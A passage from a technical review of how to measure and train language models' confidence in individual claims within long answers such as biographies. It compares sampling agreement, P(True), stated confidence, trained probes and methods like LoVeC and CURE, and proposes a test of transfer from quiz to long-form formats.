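| Sampling agreement, silence ignored | 0.40 / 0.65 | 0.13 / 0.61 | 0.23 / 0.65 |
| P(True), claim alone | 0.31 / 0.75 | 0.17 / 0.70 | 0.21 / 0.78 |
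| P(True), with context | 0.29 / 0.76 | 0.14 / 0.76 | 0.17 / 0.82 |
| Stated confidence | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.06 / 0.66 | 0.11 / 0.73 |

Sampling agreement had the most stable calibration and usually the best ranking, as long as samples that didn't mention a claim counted against it. Adding context to P(True) didn't worsen ranking for any of the three models, and it lowered the ECE in eight of nine comparisons.

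The ECE of stated confidence on one kind of long text can be a poor guide to its ECE on another. For Llama 3 (8B), it was 0.268 on biographies but only 0.035 on LongFact. The model's confidence separated true claims from false ones less well on LongFact, with an AUROC of 0.669 compared with 0.711 on biographies, so the lower ECE probably came mainly from higher accuracy. About 48% of its biographical claims were correct, while its Brier score of 0.120 on LongFact implies that about 85% were correct there. If its calibration error on biographies was almost all overconfidence, its mean confidence was about 0.74 on biographies and at most 15 points higher on LongFact. Accuracy rose by nearly 40 points, which closed most of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

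#### Larger models

Larger models stated much better calibrated confidence on biographies. The ECE fell from 0.268 for Llama 3 8B to 0.106 for the 70B version, and from 0.415 for Qwen2 7B to 0.114 for the 72B version. The ECE of sampling agreement stayed between 0.10 and 0.14 for all seven models, so the two methods had almost the same ECE at the largest sizes. Agreement still ranked claims better at those sizes, with AUROCs of about 0.83, compared with 0.72 to 0.73 for stated confidence.

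On LongFact and WildHallu, this advantage disappeared. For example, with Llama 3 (70B) on WildHallu, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.812 and sampling agreement had 0.783. A ranking of methods based on biographies written by small models may therefore not hold for larger models or other topics.

#### Whole answers and positions

Zhang and colleagues also averaged the claim scores in each answer and compared the average with the share of true claims. For sampling agreement on biographies, the three smallest models had an ECE of 0.05 to 0.09 for whole answers, compared with 0.10 to 0.14 for individual claims. P(True) with context gave a larger difference for Mistral (7B), 0.083 compared with 0.248. Scores that are too high and too low cancel in an average, so the whole-answer ECE alone would have missed most of Mistral's error.

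P(True) and stated confidence also fell from the beginning of an answer to the end, which fits the lower accuracy of later claims in GPT-4o's biographies. Sampling agreement was lowest in the middle. Zhang and colleagues suggest that answers begin and end with general statements that most samples share, such as that someone is famous, while the details in between vary from sample to sample. If so, the dip partly reflects differences in which details the samples include rather than uncertainty about the facts.

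#### Combining two methods

Combining sampling agreement with a score obtained by asking the model usually worked better than using either alone. Combining two scores obtained by asking the model did not help. Scores can be combined with a harmonic mean, which needs no labelled data. For Llama 3 (8B) on biographies, the harmonic mean of sampling agreement and stated confidence raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 0.840 and left the ECE at about 0.10. On WildHallu, it raised the AUROC from 0.820 to 0.870 and lowered the ECE from 0.111 to 0.056.

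Zhang and colleagues did better still with two rules that take disagreement between the methods into account. One of them starts from a weighted average C of the scores A and B and changes the weight according to their difference. This is equivalent to

C′ = C − γ(A − B)²

The rule lowers confidence whenever the methods disagree. With A = 0.40, B = 0.80, equal weights and γ = 0.1, it lowers the average from 0.60 to 0.58. The rule reached an ECE of 0.041 and an AUROC of 0.852 for Llama 3 (8B) on biographies. But Zhang and colleagues chose the weights and constants on a separate validation set, so this result requires some labelled claims. The choice of weights may also explain part of the gain.

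### Whether silence should count against a claim

In the experiments, counting silence against a claim mostly ranked claims better than ignoring it, although ignoring it seems more logical because a model can know a fact and leave it out. Suppose a model invents a chess prize for Korvin, and only one of 20 further biographies mentions it. Ignoring the other 19 gives the prize a confidence of 1/1, or 1.00, while counting them gives 1/20, or 0.05. Models probably repeat well-known facts more often than inventions, so silence contains some information about truth. However, counting silence also penalises true details that most biographies omit.

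Bouchard and colleagues tested the same choice with 500 biographies and 400 answers about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Counting silence against a claim ranked claims best of the three treatments for all five models on both datasets. The calibration results were less clear, as ignoring silence gave a lower ECE in five of the ten combinations of model and dataset, a higher ECE in four and the same ECE in one.

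The difference between ranking and calibration makes sense because counting silence lowers every score. This helps calibration if many claims are false, as in the small models' biographies, but it can cause underconfidence if most are true. GPT-4o, the most accurate of Bouchard and colleagues' models, had a lower ECE on both datasets when silence was ignored.

Even the ranking result reversed for whole answers about science and geography. Bouchard and colleagues averaged the claim scores in each answer and correlated the average with the answer's accuracy. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.50 when silence counted against claims and from 0.34 to 0.58 when it counted the same as support. This may be because these topics offer many true facts to choose from, so a model's answers differ in content even when they are all accurate.

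### A comparison on newer models

Bouchard and colleagues divide claim scoring into three stages: splitting an answer into pieces, scoring each piece and, if necessary, combining the scores into one for the whole answer. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Llama 4 Maverick, with ten extra samples per prompt. These models are no longer current either. The table shows the range across the five models for selected methods.

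| Claim score | Biographies, AUROC | Biographies, ECE | Science and geography, AUROC | Science and geography, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement, silence counts against the claim | 0.72–0.79 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.14–0.17 |
| Closeness centrality | 0.73–0.80 | 0.09–0.21 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.12–0.21 |
| PageRank, another graph-based score | 0.69–0.77 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.66–0.72 | 0.67–0.73 |
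| Answers to a question don't contradict each other | 0.62–0.65 | 0.17–0.29 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.22–0.27 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.09–0.23 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.06–0.28 |

Simple sampling agreement was the best choice for scoring claims. Graph-based scores sometimes ranked claims better, but by less than 0.01, and they required about three times as many model calls. PageRank's ECE is very high because its scores add up to one across all the claims and answers in the network, which makes each score close to zero and the ECE close to the model's accuracy. PageRank can still rank claims reasonably well, and recalibration could change the scale of its scores.

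Stated confidence was sometimes well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.06 for Llama 4 on science and geography, compared with 0.17 for sampling agreement. But it ranked claims worse than agreement did for every model on both datasets. This differs from the results for the largest older models on LongFact and WildHallu, so the relative quality of the two methods depends on more than model size. The six-phrase scale may also have contributed to the worse ranking, because many claims receive the same score.

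Asking a short question about a fact was a less informative check on a claim than agreement between long answers, which bears directly on the use of closed-format tests. Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern with token entropy. Measuring it on answers to separate questions averaged 0.72 across the five open-weight models, compared with 0.64 in the biography itself, but sampling agreement did better, at 0.85. Some of the difference may come from badly formed questions, so it doesn't show that models judge isolated facts poorly.

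Splitting answers into claims worked better than splitting them into sentences. The best AUROC for sentences was 0.72, and each model's best result was lower for sentences than for claims. A plain average was the best way to combine scores overall. Using the lowest claim score as the score for the whole answer lowered the correlation with accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

A tester can save money by sampling only a few extra answers. Sampling three extra answers instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, but sampling more than five usually added less than 0.01. Bouchard and colleagues therefore recommend, as the default, scoring each claim by its agreement with about five extra answers.

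#### Limits of the comparison

The AUROCs in both comparisons pool claims from all answers, so agreement may score well partly because it separates famous people from obscure ones. The lower AUROCs on science and geography would fit this explanation, since Bouchard and colleagues chose the topics with the longest Wikipedia articles, and those topics probably differ less in obscurity. Neither comparison reports AUROCs calculated within each answer, which could settle the question.

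Bouchard and colleagues counted a claim as false if the relevant Wikipedia article didn't support it, so some true claims lowered the measured accuracy. Splitting the text into claims was reliable, with only one of 410 claims misrepresenting the original. GPT-4o agreed with the main grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 89% to 92% of claims in a sample with equal numbers of each label, but this agreement doesn't reveal mistakes that both graders made.

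They also used Llama 4 to test whether a cutoff for accepting claims carries over between datasets, measuring the result by F1 score. With sampling agreement, a cutoff chosen on science and geography reached 0.812 on biographies, against 0.840 for one chosen on biographies. The transferred cutoff did no better than having no cutoff, because about 69% of the biographical claims were correct and accepting every claim would give an F1 of about 0.81.

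### What a stated number reflects

Stated confidence is the easiest score to obtain from a commercial model, but it isn't simply a report of token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model works out its confidence only when asked for it, or does so while processing the answer and retrieves the result later. They mainly studied Gemma 3 (27B) answering short questions.

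The experiments mostly support the view that the model stores a confidence estimate after answering and retrieves it when asked. Kumaran and colleagues changed the model's internal activity at the line break just after the answer, before the prompt asked for confidence, and this raised or lowered the stated number. Copying the activity from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one also lowered the stated confidence. Blocking the direct connection from the question and answer to the position that produces the confidence had no more effect than a control, but blocking that position's connection to the line break changed about 21% of the replies.

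Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. The researchers conclude that the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question. Average token probability still predicted correctness slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71.

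#### Correctness or readiness to commit

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions, mostly multiple choice, and state their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. For the four models that didn't reason at length, token probabilities predicted the choice and correctness about equally well.

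This difference could arise even if stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model withholds every answer with a confidence below 0.5. Confidence then perfectly predicts which answers it withholds, but predicts correctness only as well as the estimate allows. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the four models that didn't reason at length, the remainder still predicted whether the model withheld its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether the answer was correct (0.49).

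Kumaran interprets the remainder as a separate signal of readiness to commit to an answer. But a persistent error in the model's estimate could produce the same result. If the model overrates an answer for an irrelevant reason and uses the same estimate to decide whether to withhold it, the error will predict that decision without predicting correctness. Under either explanation, part of the stated number reflects whether the model will give the answer rather than whether the answer is right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* likewise treats a stated score as a single noisy observation, not as a calibrated probability.

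It is less certain whether the model has better information than it reports. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found an internal signal of accuracy and reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven by adjusting the stated number to match it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) also describes the problem as a failure to express available information. In Gemma 3 (4B), the spread of token probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers much better than stated confidence did. In Gemma 4 (31B), however, Kumaran could predict correctness from internal activity with an AUROC of only 0.66, about the same as from the model's stated confidence and token probabilities combined. The model's later choice to answer or withhold was predictable at 0.94. That model, at least, seems to have little extra information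 about correctness to recover.

None of these experiments tested claims taken from a long answer. If the findings apply to such claims, a model may give high confidence to a biographical claim partly because it would tend to keep to what it has written. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a related bias: the models they tested were more confident in answers that appeared in their own turn. Testers can reduce this bias by not presenting the claim as the model's own.

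### Choosing a method

The table gives a starting point for different kinds of access, budget and text. Checking calibration still requires a small labelled sample of the intended kind of text, because the same model and method can have very different errors on biographies than on other topics.

| Access and budget | Method | Text it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of alternative tokens, no extra answers | CCP | Text with many names, dates and numbers | Ranked biographical claims much worse than sampling agreement |
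| Probabilities of "True" and "False", one short call per claim | P(True) with context | Text with many details that other samples would omit | Large calibration errors on biographies by small models |
| Text only, about five extra answers | Sampling agreement, counting silence against claims | Biographies and other text where samples cover similar facts | Low scores for true but rarely mentioned details |
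| Text only, about five extra answers, one score per answer | Share of samples that don't contradict each claim, averaged over the answer | Broad topics where samples choose different facts | High scores for inventions that no other sample mentions |
| Text only, one short call per claim | Stated confidence | Well-documented topics, especially with larger models | Weak ranking and an ECE that varies greatly by topic |
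| Extra answers and one short call per claim | Sampling agreement combined with stated confidence or P(True) | Text where errors are costly | Highest cost among these options, and the best weights need labelled claims |

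## Confidence estimators trained on short or long answers

With enough labelled answers, a tester can train an estimator that predicts which claims are wrong. Labels for quiz answers are much cheaper than labels for claims in biographies, so a tester might want to train the estimator on quiz answers and use it on biographies. When Obeso and colleagues applied an estimator trained on short answers to long text, it still found errors, but its AUROC was about 0.10 lower than that of an estimator trained on long text.

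### How a probe learns to detect errors

At each of its layers, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads these numbers. In Obeso and colleagues' version, the probability that token i belongs to a wrong entity, such as a name or date, is

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the token's list of activations at a layer about 95% of the way through the model, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest p among its tokens, and 1 minus this score can serve as its confidence. The probe leaves the model's text unchanged and needs very little computation, so it can run while the model is writing.

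For long answers, the training labels come from the researchers' automatic labeller, Claude Sonnet 4 with web search. Every token takes the label of its entity, even if only part of the entity is wrong. Suppose the labeller marks "in 1931" as an error in the biography of Ilse Korvin, and the probe gives 0.1 to "in", 0.2 to "19" and 0.7 to "31". The usual loss adds up −ln p over the three tokens, which makes 4.27, and mostly pushes the probe to raise its score for "in", a word with nothing wrong with it. A second loss counts only the highest score, so it is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. The probe starts training with the first loss and gradually moves to the second:

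loss = (1 − ω) · token loss + ω · entity loss, with ω rising from 0 to 1

A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small adapters inside the model. The adapters can change what the model writes unless training penalises such changes.

### Crossing short and long training

Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes for Llama 3.1 (8B) on either TriviaQA answers or long answers to LongFact prompts, and tested each kind on both. On TriviaQA, probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on short answers. On LongFact, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long answers. Training on more short answers improved their scores, but the gap remained at every training size.

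Changing the model or the topic reduced performance less than changing the format did. LoRA probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 on text written by a different model. Probes trained on a mixture of long and short answers did as well on medical questions as on LongFact, even though their training included no medical questions.

The next table gives AUROCs for probes trained on this mixture and for three scores that need no training. Perplexity measures how unlikely the chosen token was, and semantic entropy measures how much ten sampled continuations or answers differ in meaning.

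| Method | 8B model, TriviaQA → LongFact | 70B model, TriviaQA → LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.90 → 0.76 | 0.81 → 0.71 |
| Token entropy | 0.94 → 0.74 | 0.84 → 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 → 0.72 | 0.81 → 0.71 |
| Linear probe | 0.92 → 0.85 | 0.95 → 0.87 |
| LoRA probe | 0.97 → 0.89 | 0.98 → 0.90 |

The untrained scores fell by 0.10 to 0.20 and the probes by 0.06 to 0.08. For the 8B model, token entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA but was 0.11 worse on LongFact, so a tester who chose between them using short answers would have picked the worse one for long text.

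However, the TriviaQA test was unusually easy, because the researchers asked the model each question five times and kept only those it always got right or always got wrong. This removed the borderline questions, which are hard for any score to classify. LongFact had no such filter, so part of every drop in the table comes from the choice of questions.

The models' yes-or-no judgements about their own sentences were also much worse in long text, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA. Training the models for this task helped only slightly. Labels from long answers helped much more when the estimator used the model's activations than when the model had to answer a question about its text.

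Even the best probes miss many errors. With a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of correct entities, the LoRA probes caught 68% of the errors on LongFact for the smaller model and 72% for the larger one. In a biography with 100 entities, ten of them wrong, a probe with 70% recall at that cutoff would catch seven errors and flag nine correct entities, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms.

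### Training models to express doubt

Yang and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they trained models to express doubt in words. They trained Llama 3 (8B) and Mistral (7B) on short answers, long answers or a mixture with 70% long answers, using the same number of examples each time. They first trained the models to imitate suitable answers, then applied DPO. They used the paired questions in UNCLE only for testing.

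The table shows how often Llama expressed doubt about facts it did and didn't know. The figures for known facts follow from the paper's published rates.

| Training | Short answers: unknown facts | Short answers: known facts | Long answers: unknown facts | Long answers: known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Short answers | 39% | 14% | 13% | 9% |
| Mixture | 38% | 15% | 34% | 17% |
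| Long answers | 71% | 37% | 41% | 17% |

After training on short answers, Llama doubted 13% of unknown facts and 9% of known ones in its long answers, so its doubt was a weak indicator of which facts were unknown. Training on long answers had a large effect in both formats. Mistral showed the same pattern.

Yang and colleagues conclude that training on long answers helps with short ones, but not the reverse. The benefit is less clear if doubting a known fact counts as a mistake. On short questions, Llama trained on long answers doubted more than a third of the facts it knew. It correctly answered known facts or doubted unknown ones in 65.0% of cases, compared with 63.7% after training on short answers. Mistral did better after training on short answers, at 64.1% against 60.8%. Raising the share of long examples in the training mixture also consistently worsened results on short questions.

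Training on long answers also did not clearly improve Llama's long answers overall. The model handled 51.1% of facts properly, barely more than the 50.7% without training, because a loss of correct statements roughly offset the gain in appropriate doubt. Training on a mixture of short and long answers did slightly better, at 53.6%.

### Other tests of transfer

Transfer also depends on the kind of estimator. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained estimators for Llama 2 and Mistral models on MMLU questions, either with or without answer options, and tested each on the other format. Transfer from multiple choice to free answers was harder than the reverse, and a probe on fixed activations did poorly at it. An estimator that also used trained adapters inside the model, and framed correctness as a yes-or-no question,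 did almost as well as one trained on free answers and better than a probe trained on free answers.

These models are now out of date, and each free-form answer was still a single answer to a single question. But the result is relevant to the crossed experiment, which used only linear probes. Obeso and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the data, so they expect LoRA probes to show it too. Kapoor and colleagues' findings, however, suggest that adapters might narrow the gap.

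Later evidence is mixed. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* trained Gemma 3 (4B) to state confidence that reflected how much its sampled answers agreed. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616, and the model almost always stated 5% or 95%. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) trained add-on modules to score claims. These modules outperformed untrained methods both within and outside their training domain, but worked best within it.

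One result suggests that probes trained on long text don't transfer easily to short answers. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes for Qwen2.5 (7B) on labelled LongFact text. On TriviaQA, its linear probe caught only 17% of errors at a 10% false-alarm rate, despite an AUROC of 0.83. The test may be flawed, because perplexity had an AUROC of 0.30, far below chance.

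### LoVeC: a score after every sentence

Developers can train the model to write its own confidence into a long answer instead of adding a detector. In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 (8B) and Gemma 2 (9B) to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model compares each sentence with retrieved evidence and grades it on the same scale.

If c is the stated confidence and f the grade, both divided by 10, the main part of the reward for a sentence is

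reward = 10 · [1 + (f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)) / 6.9]

The table shows this reward for an entirely true or entirely false sentence. The last column is the average reward if 80% of such sentences are true.

| Stated confidence | Reward if true | Reward if false | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 9.14 |
| 0.8 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 9.28 |
| 0.9 | 9.8 | 6.7 | 9.21 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | −10.0 | 6.00 |

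The reward is highest when the model states a confidence of 0.8, but only slightly higher than for 0.6 or 0.9. The researchers therefore widen the differences by raising the size of the reward to the power of 1.5. They also add a small bonus for correct content. In this example, 0.8 still gets the highest reward.

In LoVeC, a sentence graded 7 out of 10 earns the highest reward at a confidence of 0.7. The scores therefore mix how likely a sentence is to be true with how true it is, which makes them hard to compare with the probability that a quiz answer is correct.

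Zhang and colleagues tried two training methods. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used pairs of answers that differed only in the confidence scores attached to their sentences. The preferred answer had the fact-checker's grades as its scores, and the other had random wrong scores.

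All the training prompts came from WildHallu. The next table compares the GRPO version with LUQ, a method based on agreement between sampled answers, on the same fixed text. Each cell gives ECE-M, the version of ECE for partly correct answers, followed by the rank correlation between confidence and correctness.

| Long answers from | Llama, LUQ | Llama, LoVeC | Gemma, LUQ | Gemma, LoVeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
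| WildHallu | 0.215 / 0.568 | 0.025 / 0.570 | 0.163 / 0.500 | 0.056 / 0.522 |
| Biographies | 0.295 / 0.638 | 0.042 / 0.647 | 0.155 / 0.692 | 0.111 / 0.724 |
| PopQA topics | 0.232 / 0.625 | 0.062 / 0.628 | 0.151 / 0.626 | 0.181 / 0.642 |

LoVeC ranked sentences only slightly better than LUQ, so its main advantages were calibration and speed (about 20 times faster). With Llama, it stayed well calibrated outside the training domain. With Gemma, good calibration on one kind of long text didn't carry over to another. LoVeC's calibration error more than tripled between WildHallu and PopQA, where it was higher than LUQ's.

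Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained Llama on TriviaQA. The DPO version, the better of the two at ranking, had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for sampling agreement without training and 0.86 for a similar method trained on TriviaQA. The gap of 0.15 between the two trained methods is about three times the largest gap for Obeso and colleagues' long-trained probes. But the TriviaQA method had 174,000 training examples and LoVeC had 5,600, so the comparison can't separate the effect of format from the effect of the amount of training data.

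### CURE: separate training for confidence and accuracy

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to reason about its doubts, list its claims with a confidence for each, and only then write the answer. Their method, CURE, first teaches the model this format. It then uses DPO to teach confidence, with pairs of answers that make the same claims but differ in how well confidence matches correctness. Finally, it uses GRPO to make the claims more accurate, with the reward

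reward = Σₖ (zₖ − 0.6)

where zₖ is 1 if claim k is correct and 0 otherwise. Ten claims with seven correct earn 7 − 6 = 1. Adding a claim that has a 70% chance of being correct raises the expected reward by 0.1, while adding one with a 50% chance lowers it by 0.1, so the model learns to leave out claims that are less than 60% likely. The reward affects only the words of the claims, not the confidence values.

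An alternative is to reward accuracy and calibration together by giving each claim zₖ + 1 − (zₖ − pₖ)² points, where zₖ is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 otherwise, and pₖ is its confidence. Consider two answers with ten claims each. The first has eight correct claims and gives all ten a confidence of 1, so a reader can't use the confidences to find the errors. The second has six correct claims and gives these a confidence of 1 and the others 0, which identifies every error. Both earn 16 points, because the first answer's two extra correct claims offset its uninformative confidences.

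When Liu and Wang trained a model this way, about 95% of its confidence values rose above 0.9. On FactBench, a set of factual requests, joint training reached an AUROC of at most 0.621, compared with 0.667 for CURE. Calibration rewards can also worsen ranking when there is only one answer to score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that three such methods lowered ECE from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but also lowered AUROC from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

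The table compares CURE's accuracy with that of L2RF, an earlier method that trains for factual accuracy but not for confidence. It compares CURE's AUROC with that of the original Llama 3.1 (8B), whose confidence comes from token probabilities.

| Test | Accuracy, L2RF → CURE | AUROC, original model → CURE |
|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1% → 84.4% | 0.541 → 0.667 |
| LongFact | 79.4% → 90.2% | 0.591 → 0.669 |
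| Biographies | 47.1% → 65.9% | 0.691 → 0.676 |

CURE was more accurate than L2RF on all three sets, but on biographies its confidence was no more useful than the original model's token probabilities, despite CURE's long training. The AUROC fell slightly and the ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.189. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's good calibration on biographies to uniformly low confidence on a set with low accuracy. That could explain its low ECE, but uniform confidence would give an AUROC near 0.5, and the original model's was 0.691.

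### Why short training may fall short

The two gaps in the crossed experiment may be more similar than they look, because an easy test leaves less room for differences. Suppose the better probe on each test had the same AUROC as the linear probe in the main results, 0.92 on TriviaQA and 0.85 on LongFact. Losing 0.05 on TriviaQA would raise the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 8% to 13%, and losing 0.10 on LongFact would raise it from 15% to 25%. Both are increases of about two thirds. If so, changing the format lowers performance in both directions, and the AUROC gap on the filtered TriviaQA questions understates the loss.

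Different error rates can't explain the gap by themselves, since AUROC doesn't depend on the share of errors. They would affect calibration, which the crossed experiment didn't measure. The TriviaQA training set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If a probe is calibrated on that set and ranks entities equally well in a text where 10% are wrong, the odds of an error at every score are one-ninth of what the probe predicts. An entity with an 80% predicted chance of error would be wrong 31% of the time.

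A more promising explanation is that short questions let an estimator learn which questions are hard instead of which answers are wrong. Kapoor and colleagues tested this by replacing the answers in their training data with unrelated wrong ones while keeping the original labels. The estimator could then learn only from the questions, yet it did about as well as an ordinary probe. In a biography, all the claims answer the same request, so an estimator can't use the request's difficulty to tell which date is wrong. It has to distinguish claims within one answer, and quiz data with one answer per question provides little training for this. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) likewise links what trained confidence tracks to how closely the test questions resemble the training questions.

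Position and context probably matter too. A quiz answer comes almost immediately, while a date in a biography may follow hundreds of words about other facts. When Zhang and colleagues hid the scores of earlier sentences from LoVeC, the rank correlation for the GRPO version fell from 0.570 to 0.430. The model had learned to score each sentence in relation to the previous ones, which it couldn't have learned from single short answers. But it had never trained without those scores, so some of the fall may come from the unfamiliar format.

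The labels may also favour long training. Random labelling errors would shrink the difference between two probes, but Obeso and colleagues used the same automatic labeller for long training and long testing, so a long-trained probe can learn the labeller's systematic errors. This is plausible because the labeller wrongly flags 15.8% of correct entities. If it flagged them at random, and 30% of the entities in a text were really wrong, a perfect probe would have a measured AUROC of only 0.87. The LoRA probes reached 0.89 and 0.90, so either more than a third of the entities were wrong, the labeller is more reliable on ordinary text, or the probes had learned to predict some of its mistakes.

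Yang and colleagues tested expressed doubt in both formats against reference answers, so the labeller's habits can't explain their results. Doubt learned from short answers also predicted errors in long answers poorly.

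## Measuring transfer directly

A tester can check whether a model's calibration on quiz questions carries over to biographies by asking for the same facts in both formats. Comparing a SimpleQA result with an unrelated set of biographies doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the facts and their difficulty also change. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), for example, applies the same confidence methods to short questions and to biographies, but the two cover different facts.

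### The same facts in three formats

Suppose a tester takes 20 facts about each of 50 people from a database such as Wikidata, for a total of 1,000 facts with reference answers. One is the year Michio Sugeno received the Rosenblatt Award. The model has to supply each fact three times, in separate conversations.

| Format | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | In what year did Michio Sugeno receive the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award? (with four years to choose from) |
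| Short question | The same question without options |
| Long answer | Write a biography of Michio Sugeno that includes the year of his Rosenblatt Award (and the 19 other facts) |

The long prompt names all 20 facts so that every format covers the same ones. The tester puts them in a random order for each person, because otherwise the hardest facts might always come last. If the model leaves a fact out of the biography, the tester reports the omission separately and doesn't count it as an error.

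The tester then rewrites each answer as a claim, such as "Michio Sugeno received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010", and uses one fixed prompt to ask how likely it is to be true. If this prompt contains only the claim, a model that answers 2010 in all three formats gets the same prompt three times, so its confidence can't depend on the format. The tester therefore needs to ask twice, once with the claim alone and once with the claim and its source text (the question and reply, or the whole biography). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting the answer in the user's message to reduce models' bias towards their own text.

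Finally, the tester grades all three versions against the same reference answer, without seeing the confidence. This avoids most of the labelling problems of free biographies. But people rarely ask for a biography with a list of 20 required facts, and without such a list a model may leave out facts it is likely to get wrong. The tester should therefore also label some ordinary biographies.

### Calibration gap and two kinds of AUROC

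The next table shows invented results for such a test. The calibration gap is mean confidence minus accuracy.

| Measure | Multiple choice | Short question | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Calibration gap | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| AUROC among facts about the same person | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

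In this example, the small gap on multiple choice doesn't carry over to the biographies. The pooled AUROC barely changes, but confidence is much worse at separating true from false claims within a single biography.

The last row also applies to the short formats, where it compares only questions about the same person. Without this grouping, a tester might compare a pooled AUROC from the quiz with a within-answer AUROC from the biographies and mistake the difference for an effect of format. Suppose half the people are famous and half obscure, and the model gets 90% of the facts right about the famous people and 50% about the obscure ones. If it assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every claim about a famous person and 0.5 to every other claim, its ECE is zero and its pooled AUROC is 0.74, but its within-answer AUROC is 0.50.

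Only biographies with at least one true and one false claim count towards the within-answer AUROC. A biography with 19 true claims and 1 false claim provides 19 true-false pairs to compare, while a biography with 10 of each provides 100, so the tester has to decide in advance whether to weight pairs or biographies equally.

The tester should also report the ECE, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel in the mean gap. But the ECE is biased upwards in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated model gives confidences close to 0.8 and the tester sorts its answers into ten equal groups, the expected ECE is about 0.10 with 100 independent answers and 0.03 with 1,000. Every format therefore needs the same number of answers. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) uses the Brier score and the logarithmic loss as its main measures and the ECE only as a secondary one.

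### Separating accuracy from confidence

The calibration gap can grow because the model makes more errors or because it becomes more confident:

change in gap = (confidence in long answer − confidence alone) + (accuracy alone − accuracy in long answer)

In the table, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 7 points larger for the biographies than for the short questions. Higher confidence accounts for 1 point of the increase and lower accuracy for the other 6.

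Mean confidence can also change just because the mix of right and wrong answers changes. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) analyses two models with the same distribution of confidence for correct answers and the same distribution for incorrect ones. They differ only in accuracy, but this is enough to give them different calibration scores. The same can happen with two formats. If confidence averages 0.9 for right answers and 0.7 for wrong ones in both formats, mean confidence will still be lower in the format with the larger share of wrong answers.

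| Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 0.82 | 0.22 |

The gap grows by 16 points, although confidence separates right from wrong answers exactly as well as before. Reporting mean confidence separately for right and wrong answers in each format is therefore useful.

Comparing the two versions of the confidence prompt is a more direct check, because the claim and its accuracy are the same in both. If the model's confidence in claims from the biographies averages 0.74 when it sees each claim alone and 0.81 when it sees the whole biography, the surrounding text raises its confidence by 0.07.

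AUROC doesn't depend directly on the error rate, but it can still change with the task, for example because of lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends a ratio from psychology that measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers relative to how well the model performs the task. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) rejects this ratio for language models because differences in it can come from violated statistical assumptions. It instead measures the share of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness that knowing the confidence removes. Neither measure has become standard, so a tester would mainly use them to check a surprising AUROC.

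### Why 1,000 claims can be worth about 208

The 1,000 claims in the biographies are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence, because errors tend to cluster by person. Statisticians measure this clustering with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between answers rather than within them. With n claims in all and B claims per answer, the effective sample size is

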